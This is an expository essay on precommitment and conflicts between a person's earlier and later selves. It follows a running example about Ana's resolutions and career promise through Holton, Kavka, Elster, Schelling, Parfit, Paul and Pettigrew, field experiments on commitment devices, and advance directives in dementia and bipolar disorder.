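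Ana can still remind herself of her resolution and the reasons for it without suspending it. Holton calls this "rehearsal". She probably can't keep the thought of wine out of her mind, but she may be able to avoid working through the case for having some. Similarly, someone told not to think of the number two will almost certainly fail, but someone told not to do a long multiplication can easily comply.

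Holton supports his account with Walter Mischel's experiments on children. A child could ring a bell to get one cookie, or wait for an adult to return and get two. Children who could see either reward did much worse at waiting than children who could see neither. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang or invented games, and one took a nap. Holton thinks that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider whether to wait. Seeing them may instead have made immediate pleasure more prominent in their decision, without their reopening the question.

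Holton also argued that willpower tires like a muscle, relying partly on early studies of ego depletion. He warned that this evidence was not yet secure, and the large replications discussed earlier have since undermined it. Even if willpower doesn't run out, people may still keep resolutions by not reopening them.

In a later book, Holton described a resolution as an intention to do something and a second intention not to let contrary inclinations deflect the first. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, develops the objection that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. If a craving can change Ana's mind about drinking, it can also change her mind about whether to reconsider. Holton's earlier account partly answers this, since he thought that not reconsidering must come from ingrained habit rather than a decision made at the time, but it doesn't help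 people who haven't yet formed the habit.

Refusing to reconsider might also seem irrational, because a resolution seems to create a reason out of nothing. Holton imagines a young smoker who has good reason to quit soon, but for whom one more morning's cigarette would do little harm. If she has resolved to quit today, she should refuse it, but if she has resolved to quit next week, she has no reason to. Holton replies that the resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question. If she does reopen it, her past resolution is only one consideration among many. Persistence isn't always a virtue, however. Someone who resolves out of curiosity to go two days without water would be stubborn to continue once desperately thirsty.

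### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Sometimes a person benefits from forming an intention and gains nothing by carrying it out. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the money arrives in the morning, before the time for drinking. The person may then change their mind and keep the money.

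Suppose Ana gets this offer. She would gladly accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. If she knows at midnight that she will have no reason to drink it, she can't sincerely intend to. Kavka concludes that people can't intend something just because having the intention would pay, much as they can't believe something just because the belief would pay. Their reasons for acting limit what they can intend. Philosophers still disagree about what exactly these limits are, as Rudy-Hiller (2019) notes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*

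Edward McClennen argues that a rational person would form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it, because only people who reliably carry out such plans get the million. Bratman disagrees. He argues that the general usefulness of a habit of carrying out plans can't justify drinking the toxin when, by the afternoon, the person can plainly see that it will only make them ill.

Holton takes a middle position. He agrees with Bratman that Ana shouldn't drink once she has reconsidered, but thinks it can be reasonable to have a habit of not reconsidering. If people got the necessities of life through toxin offers, parents would sensibly raise their children to carry out these intentions without thinking again. Such offers almost never occur, so nobody has had reason to develop the habit for them. Bratman's answer seems right for the afternoon, when Ana must decide whether to drink. McClennen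 shows that being the kind of person who drinks the toxin would be profitable, but that doesn't give Ana a reason to drink it when the money is already in her account.

Keeping her resolution about wine is different, because she gets the better morning only if she abstains. But if the main benefit of resolving is feeling virtuous at breakfast, she has already had it by nine o'clock, and she is more like someone holding the toxin. Exchanges of favours are similar. If Ana's sister looks after their father this week in return for Ana doing so next week, Ana will already have benefited when her turn comes. Holton thinks she should do her share without asking whether it still benefits her, and we would think less of her for asking.

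Kavka's contract rules out external incentives, such as a legal agreement to give everything one owns to a hated political party if one doesn't drink the toxin. Ana is free to use such incentives to keep herself from drinking the wine.

### Tying oneself to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). By his definition, people bind themselves when they act now to raise the chance that they will carry out a particular decision later. The first action must work through something in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. It must also be easier to take than the later action would have been if the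 person had not bound themselves.

Thomas Schelling collected everyday examples of binding arrangements, including smokers who carry no cigarettes and have to ask other people for them, and dieters who have had their jaws wired shut. His *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* describes people as sometimes behaving as if they had two selves competing for control. The wayward self can spoil the other's plans even if it is in control only occasionally, so an arrangement that works most of the time may not be enough.

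Resolutions and binding arrangements overlap in practice. Postrel's *A Nobel Winner Can Help You Keep Your Resolutions* explains Schelling's observation that a New Year's resolution gives a person more to lose from a lapse, since they could lose their confidence and spoil the whole year as well as break the resolution.

Whether a penalty keeps a commitment in force depends on its size and timing. In the previous section's example, Ana valued drinking at 50 on the evening itself and staying sober at 33.3. A penalty that she feels immediately has to exceed 16.7 units to stop her. If she discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1, a penalty due the next day has to exceed about 33, and one due in thirty days has to exceed about 517. If she sets an immediate penalty of only 10 units, drinking is still worth 40 to her, so she will drink, incur the penalty, and be worse off than without the arrangement.

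### Which self an outsider should help

Discussions of precommitment usually assume that the self who does the binding is entitled to bind. This is easy to accept for Ulysses, who would die if he got his way while the Sirens were singing. The assumption is less clearly right in a story from Schelling's childhood, quoted in Dynamist Blog's *The Warm Little Boy vs. The Cold Little Boy*. After seeing a film about the explorer Admiral Byrd, who had toughened himself against the cold as a boy, Schelling resolved to sleep with one blanket too few. A warm boy made that decision at bedtime, and a cold boy woke up in the night and regretted it. The warm boy decided again the next evening, and he kept getting his way only because he was the one awake at bedtime.

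In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Schelling focuses on people who would, if they could, fix a later choice in advance because they know they will choose differently when the time comes. A person who simply wants coffee in the morning and wine at night has no such quarrel with themselves. When there is a quarrel, an outsider may have to take sides. One of Schelling's examples is a woman who asks her doctor beforehand to withhold anaesthetic during childbirth even if she begs for it. The law generally won't enforce such requests. An overeater, for example, can't have themselves locked in a weight-loss clinic against their later will. Schelling regretted that people get so little help with self-control, but he also recognized that it is often unclear which self deserves the help. (Psychiatric directives, in which patients consent in advance to treatment they may later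 refuse, raise the same problem.)

The ability to make binding arrangements can't settle who speaks for Ana, because Ana in the evening can make them too. She can order a case of wine that she can't return, or promise friends she'll meet them in a bar the next day. Bratman adds that successful binding isn't always self-government. Ulysses manages his behaviour over time, but he doesn't govern himself while he is tied to the mast, because the ropes determine what he does, whatever he thinks of them.

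### What happened when people could bind themselves

*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, 2002) describes a study of 99 professionals on a course at MIT who had to write three papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other chose their own, with a grade penalty for lateness. They could have made all three papers due on the last day, but most committed themselves to earlier dates. The class with fixed deadlines still got slightly better grades, about 89 out of 100 against 86. In a second experiment, 60 people proofread three texts. Those who set their own deadlines did better than those with a single final deadline, but worse than those with evenly spaced ones. So people seem to want deadlines but don't choose the most effective ones. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Alberto Bisin and Kyle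 Hyndman, 2020) also reports that many students set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines didn't appear to make them more likely to finish.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested a savings account in the Philippines that locked customers' money away until a date they chose or until they had saved an amount they chose. The researchers offered it to 710 randomly selected current or former clients of a bank, and 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group. This comparison includes people who turned the account down, so the result isn't just due to keen savers choosing to open one.

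Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) used a harsher arrangement in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test, and those who failed lost the money to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. People who were offered it were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than people who weren't, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer helped only those who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11), which is a large effect on a small, self-selected group.

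Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) compared deposits with rewards in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*. Only about 14% of smokers accepted a programme that put some of their own money at risk, while 90% accepted one that only paid rewards. Of those offered deposits, 10.2% stopped smoking for six months, compared with 15.7% of those offered rewards. The researchers estimated that deposits worked better among people who would have accepted either programme, but too few people accepted deposits for them to do better overall.

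Frank Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), the experiment closest to Ana's problem, offered 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India payments for being sober during the day. Most were willing to give up substantial unconditional payments to get the sobriety payments. The incentives reduced daytime drinking but left overall drinking unchanged, so the drivers probably moved some of their drinking to later in the day. The incentives also increased savings by about 50%.

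Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) found that binding can backfire. Low-income clients of another Philippine bank could choose a schedule of regular savings deposits and a penalty for missing them. The offer substantially increased average savings at the bank, but 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and lost money. Many seem to have chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour, as Ana would if she set hers at 10 units. The people who best understood their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default if they did.

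Gharad Bryan, Karlan and Scott Nelson's review *Commitment Devices* (2010) distinguishes "hard" devices, which impose economic penalties, from "soft" ones, which rely mainly on psychological consequences such as disappointment. Soft devices may do less harm when they fail. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015), David Laibson explains why people often don't bind themselves even when they would benefit from it. They may underestimate their future temptation, or they may want to stay flexible because the future is uncertain. Even a small setup cost can deter them.

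### What accepting a device shows

Accepting a binding device shows that a wish to restrict one's later choices was in control at that moment. Ana may sign the contract if researchers approach her at breakfast but refuse at nine o'clock on a contented evening, so their choice of when to ask would determine which attitude they record. If the contract keeps her sober, that shows the penalty was large enough to control what she did, but an equally large penalty imposed by a stranger could have had the same effect.

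Some people accept contracts without a clear wish to bind themselves. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues offered gym members contracts that penalized them for going too rarely and others that penalized them for going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. A settled wish to exercise more can't explain both choices. The researchers concluded that many people had only a rough idea of what the contracts were worth to them or misjudged their own inconsistency. Information that made people more aware of that inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts.

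Refusing a device is equally ambiguous. Ana may turn down a contract because she doesn't want to stop drinking. Or she may want to stop but expect to fail and lose the money, or worry that she will want a glass of wine at her sister's wedding.

An outsider could learn more by offering Ana the contract at different hours and asking her to explain her answers. If she accepts it at nine in the evening with the bottle open, she wants to be stopped even while she wants the drink, so the contract doesn't set one of her considered judgments against another. If she accepts it only in the morning, and in the evening calmly explains why she thinks her morning worries are exaggerated, her considered judgments do conflict. Her signature then shows which judgment prevailed when she signed, and an outsider would need some other reason to give that judgment authority.

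## When a later self may repudiate an earlier commitment

A contract about one evening's drinking puts Ana in conflict with herself for only a few hours, but a commitment meant to last for decades can conflict with what she wants once her habits, friends and values have changed. Ten years ago, after her first year in a laboratory, Ana promised herself that she would never leave research. She now has to decide whether that promise still binds her, because running the clinic or staying at home with her father would break it.

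### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a young Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

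The person who receives a promise can normally cancel it, and adding a clause that rules out later cancellation doesn't seem to change this. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Clouded judgment is an exception. Someone who has asked a friend never to give them cigarettes can't cancel the arrangement by begging for one. But the middle-aged husband is thinking clearly, so his wife can hold that he hasn't released her from her promise only if she thinks he is, in some sense, not the man she made it to.

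Parfit offers her such a sense. He thinks a person's survival over time consists largely in psychological links, such as memory, intention and character, which come in degrees. When these links become weak enough, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, as historians divide Russia's past into imperial and Soviet periods. The wife loves the young man she married. If her husband is only his later self, her promise resembles one made to someone who has since died, and nobody alive can release her from it.

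Parfit doesn't think people can talk this way whenever it suits them. If a man says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, nobody has to believe him. The wife's view is different because it sincerely expresses what she believes and whom she loves. Even so, Parfit claims only that his account of identity makes her view more plausible.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that the argument also works against the young man. If one self can't make promises on behalf of another, the young socialist had no right to sign away land that only his later self would inherit. The wife has also had about twenty years to change. If she is now only weakly connected to the bride who made the promise, her obligation has weakened too. If some connection remains on both sides, she keeps some of her duty and her husband keeps some of his power to release her, and it is unclear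 which should take priority. Beck adds that marriage vows end at death. A wife who thinks her husband has in effect died should regard herself as his widow, but the document requires the consent of his wife.

Parfit gives later selves some protection. He compares them to future generations, who have no vote and can't defend themselves. He thinks a boy does wrong if he starts smoking while hardly caring about the man he will become, who may die of it. By the same reasoning, the young nobleman should have considered his older self, whose inheritance he was giving away.

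In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent over time, whatever the metaphysical facts. They have only one body, and careers, friendships and family life make sense only over long periods. "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," she writes. On this view, the husband is the same agent he was at twenty-five, and he has changed his mind. That seems right for most promises between couples. A wife who promised to help her husband build a business can't hold him to the plan after he loses interest. But being one agent doesn't settle how much power a person has over earlier decisions. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, and states can repeal most of their laws while making a few very hard to repeal.

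Ordinary judgments partly support each side. Register's *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?* describes experiments in which people thought they deserved less punishment for past cheating when they felt less connected to the self who cheated. But they expected a future root canal to be just as bad however weak their connection to the future self. People may therefore accept something like Parfit's successive selves when they assign blame, without believing that one person has literally replaced another.

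The nobleman's cause also makes it easy to side with his wife. Suppose instead that the young man despises the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him give them land. In middle age he comes to respect them and asks her to release him. Few readers would want her to stay loyal to the young man, although his ideals were just as essential to him and the change was just as large. So the wife's best reason for refusing in the original case may be that the peasants need the land, which is a good reason but has little to do with which self she married.

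### Whether a promise to oneself can bind

Ana made her promise only to herself, so it faces Hobbes's objection that a promise she can cancel whenever she likes doesn't bind her at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* cites Rousseau's appeal to the legal maxim that nobody is bound by commitments to themselves. Other critics say that if people had rights against themselves, they could take themselves to court, which would be absurd.

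Daniel Muñoz accepts that people can release themselves from duties to themselves, but denies that this makes the duties empty. Suppose Ana promises a lift to a friend who would release her if she asked. If she doesn't ask and doesn't turn up, she has broken her promise. Similarly, a promise to herself might bind her until she cancels it. She breaks the promise if she lets her research lapse by missing one grant deadline after another, but not if she decides to end it. This answers the objection that such duties are empty, but it makes self-promises weak, because Ana could release herself from a promise not to drink and then drink.

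Paul Schofield argues that people can owe duties to themselves across time, because a person's present self can't consent for their future self. At nine o'clock tonight, Ana can't waive her morning self's claim to a clear head. In *The Just Soul* (2014), Sebo imagines two people who gradually become the day self and the night self of a single person. Sebo argues that the relations between a person's selves matter morally because they affect how those selves interact, as family ties do, not because they are important in themselves. If so, Ana in the evening can wrong Ana in the morning, much as she could wrong a relative.

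This defence works better for the wine than for the promise about research. The earlier self who wanted Ana to stay in research is in the past, and the Ana of ten years from now may be delighted that she left. If the earlier self alone could cancel the promise, nobody could cancel it now, and a remark Ana once made to herself in a laboratory would bind her for life.

Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, suggests looking to a later self instead. He argues that when people commit themselves to a future action, they rely on the perspectives of the self who decides, the self who acts, and a still later self who looks back on how the other two were related. On this view, Ana can cancel her promise, but she then relies on her later self to find the cancellation reasonable, which her decision alone can't guarantee. Hinchman is explaining intentions and choices, not promises,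 but the idea helps to distinguish releasing oneself from merely giving in. Its weakness is that Ana's choice will help to shape the self who judges it, so she might look back with approval after ten years in either job.

These defences support the modest conclusion that Ana's promise to herself gives her a reason not to drift away from research. If she wants to leave, she should decide to do so openly and for reasons she expects to stand by. How good those reasons are depends on what has changed since she made the promise.

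### Grounds for going back on a promise

Suppose Ana has *new information*. Her father has fallen ill, or another laboratory has shown that the treatment she has worked on for ten years can't succeed. She can ask whether her younger self, if told this, would have said that the promise obviously didn't cover such a case. If so, Ana can leave without rejecting anything her younger self cared about. A relative who decides for Ana could ask the same question, but it is tempting to invent convenient exceptions for someone who can no longer answer.

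*Changed values* are harder, because the younger Ana might have known all the facts and still insisted that she stay. Suppose Ana has come to care more about treating patients than about making discoveries. She is of sound mind and nobody else has relied on the promise, so by the ordinary standard she may cancel it. Her younger self may have made the promise to guard against this very change, as the nobleman did, but foreseeing a change doesn't show that it will be for the worse. A more useful question is how the change came about. If years of treating patients taught Ana how much they need her, she has probably learned something her younger self didn't know. If she stopped caring about research because a series of rejected applications made caring painful, she has reason to distrust the change.

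In a case of *lost capacity*, a head injury might leave Ana unable to understand or weigh what she would gain or lose by leaving research. She may say that she no longer cares about it, but she can't make the kind of decision that would cancel her promise. Similarly, the law in England and Wales treats people as lacking capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Ana's promise may then serve no purpose even though she hasn't cancelled it, because she can't do research either. What she now enjoys and dislikes still matters to how other people should treat her.

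Someone in a temporary state such as exhaustion may have capacity and still judge badly. If Ana decides to resign on the night a journal rejects her paper, she should wait and see whether she still wants to after a week's rest. She loses little by waiting if the post will still be there. The same test applies to her original promise. If she made it in the excitement of her first publication and had doubts by the following week, it deserves no more respect than her decision to resign.

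### Choosing a life that will change one's values

Ana's younger self didn't know what ten years of research would be like, and Ana now knows just as little about running a distant clinic. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that such ignorance is a problem for the standard theory of rational choice. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if people can't know what it is like until they have it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what they most care about. Having a first child is often both. Under the standard theory, people should give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that people facing a transformative experience can't assign those values because they don't know what the outcome would be like for them. They also don't know whether to use their current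 preferences or the ones they would acquire.

Ana could ask other doctors who have run rural clinics. If most are glad they went, she probably would be too. Paul replies that people normally want to make such choices by imagining their own future from their own point of view, and that they give this up if they rely entirely on other people's reports. Many people would accept that loss for a better decision. But Ana can't learn from the reports which preferences to use. In Paul's best-known example, a person has the chance to become a vampire, and all their friends who have become vampires recommend it, but those friends are judging by a vampire's preferences. The clinic doctors may likewise love a way of life that they wouldn't have wanted before they moved, and Ana still has to decide whether to become like them.

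Paul suggests that people can base such a choice on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Ana can at least judge in advance whether she wants to find out. But curiosity seems a weak reason to give up ten years of work, or to leave an ill father.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) keeps the standard theory but counts the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In a simple version with three selves, each self gives an outcome *o* a score *u*, and each has a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1. The overall value of the outcome is

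U(*o*) = *w*(past) × *u*(past) + *w*(present) × *u*(present) + *w*(future) × *u*(future).

For each option, Ana then multiplies the overall value of each possible outcome by the probability she now gives that outcome, and adds the results. The future score comes from the self that the outcome would produce, which for the clinic is the woman Ana would be after ten years there. If Ana thinks there is a 75% chance that this woman would score her life at 9 and a 25% chance of a 5, the average future score is 8.

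| | Ana ten years ago | Ana now | Ana in ten years (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research post | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Rural clinic | 1 | 7 | 8 |

With equal weights, research wins 7 to about 5.3, almost entirely because of the past self. If the past self has a weight of 10% and the other two share the rest equally, the clinic wins by about 6.9 to 6.0. Research wins again once the past self's weight passes about 18%, but the formula doesn't determine how much weight Ana's younger self should have.

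Pettigrew doesn't think rationality determines a single correct set of weights. If Ana's present self sets them, it may have the last word after all. Weighting her selves also raises the same problems as weighting her values. If every year of her life counts as a separate self with an equal weight, her past gains more influence every year. And her younger self may have given research a 10 only because she felt everything more intensely.

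Parfit's view suggests one way to choose. He thinks it can be rational for people to care less about a future self who will be less closely connected to them. Ana could apply this to past selves and give her younger self less weight the more she has changed. But then the more completely she abandons her old values, the less they count against abandoning them. The nobleman would barely need to consider his youthful ideals because he had lost them so thoroughly.

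### Saying "that's not who I am"

People who have changed, or want to, often say that something they did isn't who they are. People can also say this to avoid blame. Justin White, in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, explains the difference by separating how people see and value themselves from how situations strike them before they reflect. His example is Samantha, who has resolved to stop apologizing when she has done nothing wrong. She now thinks of herself as someone who stands her ground, but in a tense conversation an apology still seems called for. When she apologizes anyway, she acts on an outlook she has rejected but still has.

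White then imagines four versions of a father who stays late at work on the night of a family event he promised to attend:

- The *self-ignorant* father believes that he has a good balance between work and family.
- The *resigned* father knows that he works too much but thinks he can't change.
- The *aspiring* father is trying to change, and feels drawn both to the office and to his family.
- The father *in denial* half suspects that his family is right to call him a workaholic, but insists that they are wrong.

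Everyone except the resigned father might say "That's not who I am." The aspiring father says it to strengthen his commitment to change, and the father in denial says it to avoid changing. White thinks resignation and denial are both bad faith, because neither man takes responsibility for who he is. The resigned father denies that he can influence his outlook, and the father in denial refuses to accept that the outlook is his.

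An observer can't tell these men apart by what they do that evening, but what they do afterwards is better evidence. The aspiring father can admit that he chose to stay, apologize without making excuses, and turn down the next request to stay late. Over several months, saying no should become easier. If he disowns every late night but never refuses one, his family has good reason to think he is in denial.

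Suppose Ana takes the clinic post but spends her evenings reanalysing old data and resents patients who interrupt her. If she says she is no longer a researcher, she may be describing a change she is still making, or she may be refusing to admit that she misses the laboratory. White allows that people can discover that their aspiration was a mistake. If the resentment lasts for years while Ana honestly tries to settle in, her old habits may be better evidence of what she values than her decision to leave research.

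### Directives written before dementia

A person with advanced dementia may be unable to confirm or cancel their earlier instructions. Ronald Dworkin illustrated this problem in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her regularly had described her as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed mystery novels, though she seemed to jump around in them at random, and she painted the same picture repeatedly. Dworkin asks readers to suppose that Margo, before her illness, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease she might get once she had dementia. The directive would then apply if she caught pneumonia, even if antibiotics would probably cure it.

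Dworkin thinks her doctors should follow the directive. He distinguishes people's *experiential interests*, such as pleasure and freedom from pain, from their *critical interests* in living what they themselves consider a good life. Margo's critical interests include how her life ends, and he argues that they survive after she stops thinking about them. He also defends *precedent autonomy*, the authority of a person's past competent decisions once they lack competence. For Dworkin, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Margo can no longer do this, so her present enjoyment isn't a new decision that could replace the old one. If she were competent, she could change her decision. Dworkin thinks, for example, that if a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions later asks for blood while competent, doctors should provide it.

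Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives too little weight to the patient in front of the doctor. People who sign directives often know little about what living with dementia is like, and nobody has to inform them as a doctor must inform a patient before surgery. They may imagine constant misery, as many healthy people do when they think about disability. Margo can also no longer learn more and change her mind, as competent people can. Dresser also doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives an overall shape. She adds that if Parfit is right about identity, it is unclear why the woman who signed the directive should have power over the woman who now has pneumonia. She thinks doctors should treat contented patients whose lives clearly still have value to them.

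Register describes two studies. In one, 72% of participants thought that a man would still feel pain that came after he had lost all his memories. In the other, more than 80% said that a future person would need some of their memories to be them. Many people therefore seem to think they could feel a patient's pain without fully surviving as that patient. This helps explain why someone might reasonably plan to prevent suffering in dementia. But it also supports Dresser's argument, because if Margo's pain would count despite her memory loss, her pleasure should count too.

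Agnieszka Jaworska rejects Dworkin's assumption that people lose the ability to value things once they can no longer see their lives as a whole. Some patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still have convictions, feel proud or ashamed, and want to be useful. When such a patient objects to an old directive, they may be expressing a value, not just a passing wish. This weakens the authority of many directives, though perhaps not Margo's if she has only her pleasures left.

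Given Dworkin's description of Margo, Dresser seems to have the better argument about the antibiotics. Margo's earlier self would have a real grievance if her doctors ignored the directive, but following it would deprive the present patient of a life she enjoys. The balance changes if she is frightened and in pain most of the time, because her present interests would then also favor following the directive.

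In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease who had earlier signed a request for euthanasia. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and when she moved during the procedure, her relatives held her still. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on a written request even if the patient can no longer confirm it. The ruling gives considerable force to precedent autonomy, but it wouldn't apply to Margo, because Dutch law also requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement.

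### Asking for treatment against one's later will

People who have episodes of severe mental illness can write a *self-binding directive* while well, instructing clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. This is a form of precommitment, but other people have to carry it out, possibly by force.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 565 explained their views on self-binding in their own words.

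| View of self-binding directives | Number | Share of the 565 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed them | 463 | 82% |
| Were ambivalent | 37 | 7% |
| Rejected them | 65 | 12% |

Of the 463 supporters, 411 (89%) said their main reason was that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. Ambivalent people mostly worried about how directives would work in practice. Opponents shared those worries, and some also argued that their thinking when unwell was valid or that the directives would violate their human rights.

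Another analysis of this survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, reports that 88% of respondents wanted to plan their care for times when they lost capacity, but 64% had not done so. People were more interested in self-binding if they had experienced compulsory treatment and if they trusted mental health services. Perhaps those who had experienced compulsory treatment wanted more say in how it happened next time.

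Only 5.61% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, so the results can't show how common these views are among people with bipolar disorder. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to explain them. Even so, the 463 supporters are about half of everyone who completed the survey, including those who didn't answer that question. Severely ill people were probably less likely to take part, so the survey may mostly have recorded what people want when they are well.

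The supporters have a stronger case than the nobleman. Most of them say that illness temporarily distorts their judgment, which is the exception Parfit allows for cigarettes and for Odysseus. They don't claim that it replaces them with another self or gives them new and worse ideals. Many have been through several episodes, so they also know more about their future state than Margo did about hers. But a directive can go wrong if clinicians treat every later disagreement as a symptom. Someone who is ill may still have a good reason to refuse a drug, such as kidney damage the last time they took it.

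Under the Dutch Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act, in force since January 2020, people who can reasonably judge their own interests may draw up a self-binding statement with their clinician. In it, they specify when they should receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm, and what that care should be. A court must still approve the care.

The law in England and Wales gives people more power to refuse treatment in advance than to request it. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can make a binding advance decision to refuse a treatment, but can't bind a doctor to provide one. They can withdraw the refusal only while they have capacity. If a person meets the criteria for detention under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can often give psychiatric treatment despite an advance refusal. If the person doesn't meet the criteria, doctors can't detain them on the basis of an earlier request.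 The Mental Health Act 2025, which the government is introducing in stages, gives a larger role to *advance choice documents*, in which people record their wishes about future care. Clinicians will have to consider these wishes, but the document still doesn't have the legal force of a self-binding directive.

Both systems therefore offer limited help to someone who wants treatment before an episode becomes dangerous. A stronger law would help the people in the survey who recognize the first signs of mania and know that they will soon deny being ill. It would also let clinicians use force on people they couldn't otherwise treat against their will. A reasonable safeguard would be to review the directive with the person after each episode. If they still object to their treatment after recovering, their objection no longer comes from clouded judgment, and they should be free to cancel the directive.

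## Whether a better-informed self can settle the conflict

Most supporters of self-binding directives want clinicians to follow the judgment a patient makes when well, because it is less distorted. Some philosophers apply a similar idea to everyone, holding that a person's real values are the ones they would have after *idealization*, which means gaining information, coherence or time to reflect. If this is right, Ana's conflict may already have an answer that she hasn't worked out yet.

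### The ideal advisor

People often want things that would disappoint them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want something they would love, such as a fruit they have never tasted. But correcting someone's wants shouldn't mean replacing them with somebody else's. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that we shouldn't judge the success of a person's life by ends completely alien to that person. Idealization seems to meet both demands, because it corrects a person's wants but starts from them.

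In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed testing individual desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without praise or pressure from anyone else. He considered a desire rational if it would survive this process. Ana's wish to drink might fade if she clearly pictured the next morning every time she wanted a drink. If it didn't fade, it would count as rational under Brandt's test.

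But a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. Ana might benefit from phoning a doctor who used to run the clinic, but a fully informed Ana would have no use for the call. Peter Railton therefore treats the informed self as an advisor. Ana's advisor knows everything about Ana and her circumstances, imagines it vividly and makes no errors of reasoning. On his view, Ana's good is whatever this advisor would want herself to want in Ana's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

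Lonnie already wants to feel better and lacks only a fact about how to do so. Ana is sometimes in the same position, for example if she drinks because she wrongly believes wine helps her sleep. But she could know every fact about the research post, the clinic and her father's illness and still have three values that rank them differently. Her advisor can help only if she has resolved that conflict herself.

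### Living every life before judging it

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. An advisor who compares possible lives has to know what each would be like, and descriptions may not be enough, so she may have to experience each life herself. L. A. Paul's later work on transformative experience also starts from the problem of not knowing what an experience would be like before having it.

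If Ana's advisor lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish life. Not knowing much about the alternatives may be part of what it is like to live one, and someone who has already lived many other lives can't experience that. The order may also affect her verdict. She might find laboratory work remote and self-absorbed after thirty years at the clinic, or find the clinic repetitive after thirty years in a laboratory.

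The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next, so that earlier lives don't interfere with later ones, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then suddenly remember dozens of lives in which she had cared most about different things, and Sobel doubts that we should trust her reaction to this shock. He also worries that such an advisor might look down on an ordinary human life, much as a healthy person might dread living with severe brain damage.

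Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that one person may be unable to appreciate every life, even with a perfect memory. How a life feels depends partly on the character of the person living it. Ana might need great patience to appreciate the clinic's routines and restless curiosity to appreciate research. If her advisor has only one of these traits, she will be better at judging one life than the other. If the advisor somehow combines the traits needed for every possible life, she will be so unlike Ana that it is unclear why Ana should take her advice.

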